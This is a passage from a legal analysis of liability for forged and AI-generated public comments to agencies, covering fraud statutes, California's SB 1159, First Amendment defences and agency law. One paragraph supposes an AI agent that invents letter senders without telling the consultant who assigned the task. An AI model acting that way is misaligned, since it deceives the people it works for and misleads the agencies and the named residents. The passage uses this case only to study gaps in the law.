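But the platform may have defrauded its own customer. It received $120,000 from the consultant for 20,000 letters, and if it promised that every sender had consented, it got that money by lying. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor had won public repair work in Philadelphia by falsely claiming that it would buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court held that obtaining money through a material lie can be wire fraud even if the defendant did not intend to cause the victim a net loss. So the platform could not defend itself by arguing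 that the consultant got what it wanted when the rule failed.

On this theory the consultant is a victim, and so is the client if it received the same false assurance. It fits the lead generators of 2017, who sold consent records they had made up. The theory does not help against a consultant or client who knew the truth, because nobody deceived them.

These federal laws are much less useful when the letters go to a regional air district. Section 371 does not apply to a scheme that targets only the district, because the district is not a federal agency. Section 1001 ordinarily doesn't apply either. Courts have sometimes applied it to false reports sent to state agencies that enforce federal environmental law, and a prosecutor might cite the federal Environmental Protection Agency's role in approving state air pollution plans. But that argument would be weak for letters about a local proposal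 that the board rejected and never sent to the federal government. Wire fraud can involve any victim, but somebody must still stand to lose money or property.

### State fraud and impersonation laws

New York's Executive Law 63(12) allows the state's Attorney General to sue a person or company for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in carrying on business. Its definition of fraud includes any deception, misrepresentation or concealment. New York courts have generally looked at whether the conduct tended to deceive, without requiring proof of intent to deceive. The remedies include orders to stop, restitution, damages and disgorgement.

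The platform in the example would struggle to defend itself under this law if its business had a sufficient connection to New York. It sent thousands of false letters in the course of its business, and even a manager who carelessly failed to check the records might have broken the law. The Attorney General must still show that each defendant took part in the fraud, which was the problem with the broadband companies in 2017. The law is also of little use against a person who forges comments as a hobby.

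California's online impersonation law, Penal Code section 528.5, makes it a crime to knowingly and credibly impersonate another real person online, without their consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. A conviction can bring up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,000.

The 8,000 letters meet most of these requirements if the names belong to real people. The manager knew that these people had not consented, and the public body had reason to believe that they had written the letters. However, the manager's purpose was to fill a quota and influence a rule, and the manager may not have wanted to harm the people named. It is also unclear whether deceiving a board to obtain a favourable decision counts as "defrauding" a person under this section.

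California's identity theft law may fit better. Penal Code section 530.5 applies to anyone who wilfully obtains another person's identifying information and uses it for an unlawful purpose without consent. Unlawful purposes can include intentional civil wrongs, such as invasion of privacy, as well as crimes, according to a court decision cited in the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2025).

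California's unfair competition law lets public lawyers bring civil suits over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office explains that the law makes a breach of almost any other law a separate ground for a lawsuit. The office also advised that it may be unlawful to use AI to deceive, including through chatbots and deepfakes that appear to represent people who never existed. This advice does not bind courts, but it suggests that the office thought it could act against some AI deception without new legislation.

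The Attorney General and certain local prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 8,000 letters as a violation, the maximum would be $20 million. The court could impose a much smaller penalty after considering how serious the conduct was and the defendant's assets. A private person can sue under this law only after losing money or property, which will exclude most people whose names were used on comments without permission.

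California's bot law, which passed in 2018 and took effect in 2019, doesn't cover comments on a board's heater rule. It forbids using a bot to mislead another person about its artificial identity in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election, and a board's vote on a rule is neither of these. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account whose activity is entirely or almost entirely not the result of a person, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). Even in an election, a consultant who reviewed and sent each batch of letters could argue that this definition doesn't apply.

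### What SB 1159 changed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026, and it became chapter 863 of that year's statutes. It has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. It will not apply to the 2025 email campaigns in Southern California and the Bay Area, which helped prompt it. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it in committee or on the floor of either house.

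The original February version of the bill said only that AI systems and robots were not "persons" or "members of the public" under a list of laws on public participation, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). So an agency would not have to treat a bot's submission as a human's. When a senator asked in March how the state would enforce this, the bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, replied that there was "nothing to enforce in the bill", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026).

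The final law keeps those definitions in seven acts, which cover public records, open meetings, state rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning. The definitions may have little practical effect. Staff for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 1159* (2026) that no government agency was treating AI as a person anyway.

That committee proposed the provision that matters most for liability. New Government Code section 8319 bars a person from knowingly using AI to make a false claim that a human being dealt with a government agency, for example by appearing at a hearing or submitting a comment. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). In California's Government Code, "person" normally includes companies, so any of the four parties could break this rule.

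Section 8319 is broader than the online impersonation law. It does not require a purpose of harming or defrauding anyone, and it appears to cover invented people, because a letter from a resident who does not exist still falsely represents that a natural person wrote to the agency. Unlike the federal false statements law, it also clearly covers letters to a regional air district.

Section 8319 does not prohibit AI-written letters as such. At the June hearing, Assemblymember Carl DeMaio asked about an advocacy group's portal that writes a letter for a person to review and agree to send. Cabaldon said this would be entirely lawful, and that it would be enough for the person to act "in any form", even for one second and without much thought, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The 12,000 authorised letters in the example are therefore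 lawful under section 8319, even if AI wrote every word.

Vague consent, such as the general opt-in to energy infrastructure that Williams described in North Carolina, is harder to classify. Cabaldon's remarks suggest that a little human involvement would be enough, but a court would start with the text and decide whether the named person really submitted the information or otherwise engaged with the agency.

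### Who "uses" the AI, and what they must know

Section 8319 does not define "use". In the example, the platform is the clearest user because it instructs the model, attaches names to the letters and sends them. If the manager knew that 8,000 people had not consented, the platform has probably broken the rule.

Whether the consultant used AI depends on how the work is organised. A consultant who logs in to the software, uploads a list and orders the letters is using AI in the ordinary sense, but one who buys 20,000 letters and leaves the production to the platform can better argue that only the platform used it. The answer could therefore differ between North Carolina and Southern California, where CiviClick had different roles.

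The client is usually further removed from using the AI. It might be a user if its staff had access to the software or directed the AI's work, but paying for a campaign is not obviously the same as using every tool involved. The model developer runs the model on its servers, so in a technical sense it also uses AI. But the developer does not choose the senders, and it can seldom tell from a request for a letter whether they agreed. If it released the model for download, it may not even know the campaign exists.

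The word "knowingly" narrows the rule further. Read naturally, it requires the defendant to know both that AI is involved and that the representation is false. A manager who intended the fraud or knew about it would be liable, but a careless one would not, and a reckless one probably would not be either. A manager who deliberately refused to open the consent records might be liable if the court treated wilful blindness as knowledge.

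This creates a gap when one company uses the AI and another invents the consent. Suppose a lead generator that doesn't use AI sells the platform 8,000 names with consent records it knows are false. The platform uses AI but believes the records, so neither company clearly fits the wording. A court might still hold the lead generator responsible for causing an innocent company to send the letters, but section 8319 does not mention causing, directing or helping someone else to break the rule.

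AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, could create the same gap inside a single company. A consultant might tell an agent to generate opposition to a rule, and the agent might invent the senders without reporting it. Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* reports that another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants in civil cases over harm from arguing that AI they developed, modified or used acted autonomously. But a consultant who did not know that the senders were invented could still raise that as a defense, because section 8319 requires knowledge.

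### The same fraud without AI

A company that forges 8,000 letters with an ordinary template does not break section 8319. The section defines AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and a program that only inserts names into a fixed letter does not do that. The 2017 lead generators did not need AI to copy names and make up consent records.

Because of this distinction, the law might not cover even a campaign like the one that inspired it. Cabaldon told the Assembly committee that an AI system had generated about 20,000 emails to the Southern California air district. CiviClick denies using AI in that campaign. If the denial is true, section 8319 would not have applied, even if it had been in force and every sender had been fictitious.

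If a platform used a model to write the letters and ordinary software to add the names, it could also argue that the AI only produced an opinion and that the false representation came from the ordinary software. This argument is weak if the model wrote in the first person as a particular retired teacher. It is stronger if the model produced one general letter that the platform copied 8,000 times. Investigators would need the platform's internal records to establish which happened, since tools that detect AI text are unreliable.

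A forged letter misuses a person's name and gives the agency false information whether or not AI wrote it, so it is hard to see why the victim's position should depend on the software. Section 8319 has no minimum number of letters, so it covers one letter forged with AI but not a million forged with a template. It therefore doesn't match the best argument for a special rule, which is that AI makes it easier to forge convincing letters in large numbers.

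### A prohibition without a penalty

Section 8319 does not provide for a fine, a prison sentence or a private lawsuit. California by default treats a "public offense" with no stated penalty as a misdemeanour, but the section does not declare a breach to be a public offence. Bills that create crimes normally carry a notice about the costs they impose on local authorities. The official digest of SB 1159 has no such notice, which suggests that the legislature's lawyers did not think the bill created a crime.

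The unfair competition law is the most likely way to enforce section 8319. The Attorney General or a local prosecutor could argue that a platform's breach of the section was an unlawful business practice and seek up to $2,500 for each violation. This argument would probably work against all four commercial parties in a campaign, provided each had used AI with the required knowledge. It would be much harder to make against a resident who forged letters for personal reasons, because that person was not carrying on a business.

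A prosecutor might also combine section 8319 with the identity theft law. From January, section 8319 will make it unlawful to falsely represent to an agency that someone has written to it, so using that person's name and address to do so could count as using them for an "unlawful purpose". This argument is untested, and it works only if the name belongs to a real person.

Cabaldon told the Assembly committee that some local government supporters had suggested making people submit comments under penalty of perjury, which would expose commenters to prosecution for deliberate lies. Cabaldon refused because this would make it harder for people to take part. A civil fine for companies that knowingly forge comments would avoid that problem, since ordinary commenters would not have to swear to anything.

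| Law | Can it cover letters to a local or regional board? | Can it cover invented people? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, section 1001 | Rarely | Yes | Showing that the false name was material |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States, section 371 | No, if only the board is a target | Yes | Proving an agreement |
| Wire fraud | Yes, if the scheme aims at money or property | Yes | A rule or permit decision is not property |
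| New York Executive Law 63(12) | Yes | Yes | Showing that each defendant took part |
| California online impersonation, section 528.5 | Yes | No | Proving a purpose of harming or defrauding |
| California unfair competition law | Yes | Yes | The fraud must be a business practice |
| California bot law | No, for comments on rules | – | Covers only sales and elections |
| California Government Code section 8319 | Yes | Yes | Requires AI and knowledge, and has no penalty of its own |

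### Objections to SB 1159

The bill's main opponents were Oakland Privacy, a coalition that campaigns on privacy and civil rights, and the First Amendment Coalition, which defends free speech and access to government records. They feared that officials would use the bill to ignore real people.

Oakland Privacy argued that fraudulent bulk emails existed before AI and that agencies already had ways to handle them. It warned that officials might answer unwelcome speech with "you're not human, you're an AI". It also said that agencies could not reliably identify human commenters without invading their privacy, especially because California's local open meetings law lets people comment under an alias.

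The First Amendment Coalition worried that officials would ask people whether they had used AI, which could discourage them from speaking. It also wanted journalists and researchers to be able to use AI to draft public records requests, including requests to many agencies at once. It pointed out that agencies could already ask people to narrow requests that were too broad.

The June amendments partly addressed this by allowing people to use AI for their own engagement with government, including as assistive technology for a disability, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the committee that the amendments had largely resolved the group's specific privacy concerns. But Rosenberg still wanted the public records law removed from the bill, and warned that detection tools worked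 less well on text than on images. The final version kept the public records law.

The law does not define ordinary participation, and the exception may not help a researcher who sends AI-drafted requests to hundreds of agencies, since few people ordinarily do that. Cabaldon said the burden would be on agencies and that a city attorney would want to be "airtight sure" before disregarding a comment. That should make officials careful, but the final text contains no procedure for people whom agencies mistake for bots.

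These objections mostly concern the definitions of "person". Section 8319 raises fewer of these problems because it prohibits deception and does not authorise an agency to discard anything. To avoid the dispute, a state could adopt the prohibition without the definitions.

### The right to petition

A defendant might argue that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and the right to petition the government, protects even deceptive comments to government. This argument usually starts with the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects people from antitrust liability for trying to influence government. Courts have extended the doctrine to some other civil claims.

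The first case, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), involved something close to modern astroturfing. Railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, and the firm made some of the material appear to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the campaign did not violate antitrust law, even though it was deceptive.

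The Court has been less tolerant of deception in more formal settings. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), it recognised a right to petition agencies and courts, but said that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" do not have the same protection in adjudication, where an official applies legal standards to a particular case. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal failed by four votes. The Court refused to protect this conduct because the association was private, and explained that protection depends on the context and nature of the activity.

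Public comments are submitted in both kinds of proceeding. The Ohio solar permit decision resembled adjudication, because a board applied a legal standard to one project. The Southern California vote was more political, because the board was choosing a general policy for the region. Federal rulemaking is in between, because an agency makes general policy but must explain its decision based on a record that a court can review.

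In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission held that deliberate misrepresentations in rulemaking could lose the doctrine's protection. It had accused the oil company Unocal of misleading California's air regulator about the company's patent interests while the regulator was writing fuel standards, and the ruling allowed the case to continue. The Commission emphasised that Unocal's statements were factual and verifiable. Whether a particular resident agreed to send a letter is also a verifiable question of fact.

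The doctrine is also a poor fit for laws that directly prohibit fraud. Noerr concerned whether Congress had meant antitrust law to cover political campaigns, whereas section 1001 and section 8319 expressly cover false statements or false participation. A client's right to petition in its own name does not include signing for 8,000 strangers. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the right to petition does not give absolute immunity to someone who defames another person in letters to the President.

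### Anonymous and false speech

The First Amendment protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), Margaret McIntyre distributed leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because the leaflets did not carry the author's name. The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature but accepted that the state could punish fraud directly.

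Leaving out one's own name is different from using somebody else's. Readers of an anonymous leaflet can see that it is unsigned and discount it accordingly, whereas a forged letter misinforms them about a real person. Pseudonyms are less straightforward, because a resident may have good reasons to comment under an invented name. The deception is much clearer when one author invents 8,000 residents, because the names then misrepresent how many people hold the view.

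False speech also has some constitutional protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received a military medal. Six justices agreed on the result, but four applied a demanding test and two applied a more lenient one. Both groups distinguished this law from narrower laws against lies, such as those on false statements to government officials and impersonation, which protect government processes or identifiable people from harm.

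That distinction supports section 8319 when someone sends a forged comment to an agency. But the section may go further, because it covers falsely representing that a person engaged with an agency, even if the representation isn't made to the agency. A realistic AI video of a mayor testifying at a hearing might qualify if a critic posted it on social media. The section does not require the lie to be material, and it has no express exception for satire. California has already had trouble with broad rules on AI speech. Legal challenges have blocked two of its 2024 laws on election deepfakes, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. A court could avoid much of the problem by reading section 8319 to cover only deception directed at an agency.

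### Why hidden sponsorship is harder to punish

Suppose all 20,000 people in the example had read and approved their letters, but none of the letters mentioned that a company had paid for the campaign. Each letter would come from the person named on it, so even if officials felt deceived, a prosecutor would have to identify a false statement or a legal duty to reveal the sponsor. Courts have generally required such a duty before punishing someone under section 1001 for concealing a fact. Section 8319 would not apply, because real people would have engaged with the agency.

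A hidden sponsor also has stronger constitutional arguments than an impersonator. *Noerr* protected a campaign that concealed the railroads' role, and *McIntyre* protected a speaker who withheld a name. An impersonator uses the name of someone who has a right not to have words attributed to them. Impersonation is also easier to prove, because investigators can ask the supposed sender. To find a hidden sponsor, they may need contracts and bank records, and money from a company does not show that its supporters are insincere.

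Legislators can deal with hidden sponsors by requiring disclosure in advance. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made paid lobbyists register and report their finances, after interpreting it to cover mainly direct communication with members of Congress. But the current federal lobbying law does not generally require a company to report what it spends on persuading the public to write to officials. A company can therefore often pay for thousands of genuine letters and lawfully keep its name off them.

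## When must the client answer for what its consultant did?

A client that orders forged letters is liable for the fraud itself. More often the client orders letters, and someone further down the chain forges them without being told to. Several legal rules can still make the client liable, but most depend on how much it controlled the work or what it knew.

### Employees and contractors

Agency law sets out when one person must answer for what another does. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises rules that American courts often follow, although it does not bind them. It defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control.

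An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if it knew nothing about them. A worker counts as an employee for this purpose if the principal has the right to control "the manner and means" of the work. In the invented example, the platform's manager sent 8,000 unauthorised letters to meet the platform's target, so the platform is liable for what the manager did. The client would likewise be liable if its own public affairs staff had run the campaign.

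But the client hired a consultant, which hired a platform. An independent contractor decides how to do a job, so its customer is usually not liable for its wrongs. A client can demand 20,000 letters by June without controlling how the platform finds the names. The parties' conduct matters more than what their contract calls the relationship. A client that picked the names and approved each mailing would find it hard to claim that it had no control. Williams, the pipeline company in North Carolina, could apparently stop the emails sent on its behalf, but that is weaker evidence of control, since most customers can cancel an order.

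One exception, especially relevant to forged comments, covers non-physical wrongs such as misrepresentation. According to Lumen Learning, a publisher of online textbooks, a principal is liable for these even when the agent is not an employee, though it is usually not liable for physical damage such an agent causes. For the client to be liable, the contractor must be an agent, and the misrepresentation must generally fall within the contractor's real or apparent authority. A lobbyist who speaks to board members for a client is plainly an agent, while a firm that sells a list of names is probably just a supplier.

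A client can also remain liable when the law gives it a duty that it may not delegate. If a statute gave clients such a duty to confirm each signatory's consent, a client that paid a platform to do the checking would still be responsible for it. Federal law on public comments imposes no such duty.

An agent with permission to hire help can appoint a subagent, who is also an agent of the original principal. In Southern California, the consultant Matt Klink said the campaign had used "a trusted partner, CiviClick", according to Government Technology. Whether CiviClick was a subagent of the unnamed client depends on what the client allowed Klink to do and whether CiviClick agreed to work under the client's control. Subagency would be harder to prove for the longer chain of subcontractors behind the 2017 net neutrality comments.

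### Authority and ratification

A principal is liable for a wrong that it gave its agent actual authority to commit, and the agent is liable as well, according to Open Casebook. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done, so it need not be in writing. A client that insists on proof of consent has not authorised forgery, but one that says "get me 20,000 names and don't tell me how" may have, even if it later denies it.

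Apparent authority depends on what an outsider believes. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for federal juries, requires proof that the supposed principal caused the outsider to believe that someone was its agent, and that the outsider reasonably relied on that belief and was harmed as a result. A client that sends a consultant to a board as its representative could be liable under this rule for the consultant's lies. The rule is hard to apply to forged letters, because the board thinks residents wrote them and may not know the client exists.

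Under a separate Restatement rule, a hidden principal can be liable if it has notice that its agent may lead someone into a harmful decision and does not take reasonable steps to tell that person the facts. A board's claim under this rule would be unusual, because the rule was developed for business dealings and the board would have to show that it had harmed its own position by dropping a regulation.

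A principal ratifies an agent's act by accepting it afterwards through words or conduct, which can include keeping the benefit. The principal must generally know the important facts when it does so. A client that learns 8,000 of the 20,000 letters are forged, and then cites all 20,000 as evidence of public opposition, has probably ratified the fraud.

A client's silence is a harder case. In 2009 a pro-coal group hired a public affairs firm that sent forged letters against climate legislation in the names of local NAACP leaders, women's groups and veterans, according to Good Authority, a political science site. The coal group learned of the forgeries before the House of Representatives voted, but the lawmakers who had received the letters did not find out until afterwards. Such a client cannot undo a favourable vote, but it can warn the recipients beforehand. In North Carolina the emails stopped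 once a county official complained, which is evidence that Williams did not ratify them.

These rules come mainly from private lawsuits over civil wrongs and do not automatically carry over to the statutes that public authorities enforce. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court refused to hold Visa liable under the state's unfair competition law for merchants' lottery solicitations, holding that liability required personal participation in the unlawful practice and control over it. But in *People v. JTH Tax* (2013), another California appeals court held a tax preparation company liable for its franchisees' misleading advertisements because the franchisees were its agents. A client that left everything to its contractors would rely on *Emery*, and a prosecutor would look for evidence that the client had control.

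### Conspiracy and careless hiring

A client that agrees to a fraud is liable even if others carry it out. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a member of a federal conspiracy can also be guilty of foreseeable crimes that other members commit to further it. Prosecutors can prove the agreement from the client's conduct, but showing that the client merely suspected fraud is not enough. If the client learned that the first batch of letters was forged and then ordered a second batch from the same supplier, a jury could infer that it had agreed to more forgery.

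A client can also be liable for its own negligence in choosing or supervising a contractor. In 2017, a client that checked references for LCX, the digital advertising firm in the net neutrality campaign, might have found nothing wrong. Choosing LCX looks like a mistake now because New York's investigators later established that it fabricated all or nearly all of the consent records in at least three other campaigns, according to BuzzFeed News.

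It is easier to argue that a client supervised badly, because checking a sample takes little work. In the invented example, 40% of the named senders had not consented. If ten named senders, chosen at random, answered truthfully, the chance that none would disown the letter is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. Getting ten answers could take some effort. The Southern California air district contacted about 175 people and received five replies. At that rate a client would have to contact 350 people, which is still a small job in a $300,000 campaign.

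However, a claimant suing for negligence must usually prove a loss, and carelessness is not enough to violate a statute that requires knowledge, such as the federal false statements law or California's new section 8319.

### What counts as wilful blindness

Many clients will say they did not know what their consultant did. The leading case on when a court may reject that defence is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Hong Kong company Pentalpha bought an SEB deep fryer abroad, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying the fryers to an American company.

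The law in question required Pentalpha to know that the sales it encouraged would infringe a patent. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough, and set two conditions:

1. The defendant personally believed that the fact was very likely true.
2. The defendant deliberately did something to avoid finding out.

Pentalpha met both requirements. It knew that SEB's fryer was valuable and that models made for overseas markets usually lacked US markings, and it kept the crucial fact from its own lawyer. The Court could see no reason to withhold that fact except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

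The Court set the standard above recklessness. It also rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk", partly because that test did not require active efforts to avoid the truth. Requiring such efforts is the main difficulty with applying the doctrine to clients, who can usually stay ignorant by not asking.

Appeals courts have disagreed about whether failing to ask is enough to make ignorance deliberate. *Global-Tech* cites one decision under which ignorance is deliberate if a defendant has notice that crime is particularly likely and intentionally fails to investigate. A prosecutor would quote that decision, and the client would respond that the Court's phrase "active efforts" requires more than not asking.

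Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing, "Willful blindness is not knowledge". He thought blame might depend on a person's reasons for staying blind. A client could have a good reason not to look at signatories' records, such as protecting the signatories' privacy, though it could still hire an auditor to check the records on its behalf. Kennedy also noted that juries can often infer actual knowledge from the same facts, without any special doctrine.

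The case concerned patents, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) concluded that the case's standard could apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge. That would include knowingly making false statements to an agency. State courts can define knowledge differently under their own statutes.

### Warning signs

A guaranteed number of letters is only weak evidence of fraud, because a supplier with a large database can keep contacting people until enough agree. The guarantee is more suspicious if the supplier cannot say how many people refused, since a real campaign produces refusals as well as signatures. Before paying, a client could ask how many people signed and how many refused.

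A low price also proves little about whether signatures are genuine unless the client knows what share of people agree to sign when asked. Each genuine signature costs roughly the cost of showing one person the request, divided by that share. If showing someone the request costs half a cent and one person in 100 agrees, each signature costs 50 cents, close to the 49 cents per comment that Broadband for America spent. If only one person in 1,000 agrees, a genuine signature costs $5, and a supplier charging 49 cents is either losing money or making up names.

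Complaints from supposed signatories are much stronger evidence, because these people know whether they agreed. A few complaints among millions of letters could be mistakes, since some people forget what they have signed. But if a client checks a random sample and half the people in it deny writing, it can hardly claim to believe the other letters are genuine. A client that then told its consultant to stop calling supposed signatories would meet both parts of the *Global-Tech* test.

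### The "direct knowledge" finding

New York's investigators found that the organisers of the broadband campaign knew about complaints. According to the Attorney General's report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), news stories appeared in May 2017 about people who said that comments in their names were unauthorised. Broadband for America had begun to submit comments shortly before. It and its lobbying firm knew of these stories, "discussing and linking to them in emails". The report said that the warning signs continued for months. It also criticised the organisers for "paying dubious vendors for volume rather than quality", according to New Statesman (2021).

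The office still did not find a violation, because it had no evidence of "direct knowledge", according to the report as quoted in Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. "Direct knowledge" does not appear in the state's business fraud statute, and it sounds narrower than the standard in *Global-Tech*, which allows a court to treat someone as knowing a fact they took care not to confirm. The finding was a prosecutor's conclusion about one set of evidence, so it does not bind a court in a later case.

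The red flags probably would not have met the *Global-Tech* test on the published evidence. The emails show that the organisers knew of the complaints, but not that they believed fraud was highly probable. They could have thought the complaints were isolated, or that somebody else had filed the comments. No published evidence suggests that they took active steps to avoid the truth, such as cancelling an audit. Hiring through several layers of companies could have been such a step, but it is also an ordinary way to run a large campaign.

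Recklessness fits better, because the organisers knew that people were disowning comments, had an obvious way to check and went ahead anyway. A court might have gone further and treated a deliberate failure to investigate as wilful blindness, but probably only for comments filed after the complaints began. An email from an executive saying that the names were probably fake and that it was better not to ask would have made wilful blindness much easier to prove.

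### Should the client pay regardless of what it knew?

The case for making the client pay even if it did not know what the consultant did is that the client gains from the campaign, chooses the supplier and can usually afford the penalty. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley argues more generally that someone who chooses to do more by hiring an agent than they could do alone should bear the foreseeable costs as well as take the benefits. She acknowledges the objection that appointing an agent is too remote a cause of what the agent later does, but answers that the agent is dealing with other people only because the principal chose to use one.

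Forged consent is foreseeable after the 2017 case. But Dalley's argument is about agents who act under a principal's control, so it applies less strongly to a client that bought a finished service from an independent firm.

A better argument is that a knowledge requirement rewards clients for not checking. Suppose the client in the invented example could check all 20,000 letters for $1 each and remove the 8,000 forgeries. Suppose also that if it sends the forgeries, investigators have a 10% chance of catching the fraud, and the penalty is $100 per forged letter, or $800,000 in total. Under strict liability, not checking has an expected cost of $80,000, so the client should spend the $20,000. If only a client with knowledge must pay, one that never checks expects to pay nothing. Checking would cost it $20,000 and could create the evidence that makes it liable.

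However, strict liability for clients might lead lawful groups to stop hiring help to reach the public. A small charity could check carefully and still send 200 false letters out of 20,000, which would cost it $20,000 at the same rate, plus legal fees. A large company could treat that as a business expense. In 2021 a coalition of advocacy groups urged federal agencies not to treat mass comments from the public like fraudulent ones, according to Free Press, a media advocacy group. It said that such participation was especially important for Black, Latinx, Indigenous and other communities of color. The coalition was responding to proposed advice on managing comments, but strict liability could discourage the same groups.

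The Constitution may also limit a client's liability for what its consultant did. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had sued over a civil rights boycott in which some participants used violence. The Supreme Court held that the NAACP could not be liable unless it had actually or apparently authorised the unlawful conduct, or had ratified it, because broader liability would burden the freedom of political association. The case concerned damages for the acts of a boycott's supporters rather than a fine for a paid contractor's forgery, but an advocacy group could still use it to challenge a law that made it pay for every forgery by a supplier.

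The objection is much weaker against a duty to take reasonable care. A charity that checked a sample of the comments and kept proof of consent would not be liable for the forgeries it missed. But a client that ignored months of complaints could not defend itself by saying it had no direct knowledge.

### Checking consent and naming the payer

The New York Attorney General came close to this when, as Next TV reports, the office advised advocacy groups to "take steps to ensure" valid consent. The wording calls for care but not a guarantee that consent is valid. The office did not say what steps would be enough, and its advice created no legal duty. A duty based on this advice would also not cover a company that pays an advocacy group but files nothing itself, unless lawmakers extended it to whoever funds the campaign.

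The office's proposal that intermediaries disclose who they are and who helped them would add to federal law, because the Administrative Procedure Act has no general rule that commenters must name whoever paid for their comments. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), suggests tools for removing duplicates and encourages campaigns to collect multiple signatures on a single comment. If agencies followed these recommendations, sending thousands of separate letters would be less useful, but the agencies could still not know who had paid for the letters.

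Some states require more. New York's lobbying law covers many paid appeals urging the public to contact officials, and both the lobbyist and the client must file reports. California requires reports from those who spend $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state legislation or regulation, but this may not cover a campaign aimed at a regional air district. These reports go to a lobbying regulator or another state office, often after the decision, so the officials who read the letters may not see the reports in time. SB 1159, as posted on GovBuddy, adds no duty to name the payer.

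Federal appeals courts already generally require outside groups that file briefs to say whether anyone else paid for the brief and, if so, who. An agency could ask the same of anyone who submits comments in bulk, but not of individual residents who send their own letters.

Lawmakers could also make both the payer and the firm it hires responsible for the disclosure. AB 1130, a California bill on paid political posts, would do this for elections, according to CalMatters. If a post lacked the required disclaimer, the campaign committee and the person it paid would be jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the whole penalty from either. The committee would also have to warn the person about the penalties. A similar rule for public comments would give the client a reason to check that its consultant had named it.

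## Who is harmed, and can it be proved?

Fabricated comments can harm the people named on them, the agency that receives them and members of the public who would have benefited from a different decision. The people named can easily prove that they did not write the comments, but few have lost money. The public may have lost much more, but it is very hard to prove that the comments caused the loss.

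### People whose names were used

California lets people sue anyone who uses their name without consent to gain an advantage, even if the advantage is not commercial. The state's online impersonation law also lets victims sue over damage or loss. Someone who finds their name under a letter about gas heaters may have a claim, but can often prove little harm beyond annoyance and embarrassment. The harm is greater if the letter damages a relationship, for example by making a teacher appear to attack their own school board.

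A fixed minimum payment would avoid the problem of valuing this harm, but the one in section 3344 of California's Civil Code probably does not apply. It sets a minimum of $750 for knowingly using someone's name to advertise or sell products, and a letter opposing a rule does not advertise a product. If the section did apply, the minimum would total $6 million for the 8,000 people in the invented example who never authorised their letters. In 2026 California passed SB 1111, which extends the state's protection to realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). It could help someone whose voice a campaign faked in a message to a board member, but a typed name is neither a voice nor a likeness.

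To sue in federal court, a claimant must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to other businesses could sue for damages, because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the company's files.

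The 8,000 people in the example are more like the first group, since the platform sent the letters to a public body. They would still have to persuade the court that their injury resembles a traditional one, such as the misuse of a person's name. People whose names appeared only on letters the platform stored but never sent would probably lack standing in federal court, even if a statute gave them a right to sue. State courts can allow more of these claims, because the federal standing rules do not bind them.

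Nobody can sue on behalf of an invented resident, and families often cannot sue over the misuse of a dead relative's name. A campaign that invents all of its supporters may therefore have no private victims of this kind.

### The agency

An agency loses staff time when it reads, sorts and investigates forged letters. At three minutes a letter and $50 an hour, 8,000 letters would take 400 hours and cost $20,000. The agency might not recover that money. In *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986), a California appeals court refused to let public bodies recover the cost of policing an anti-nuclear protest, because no statute authorised it. Courts in many other states also generally expect taxpayers to pay for ordinary public services.

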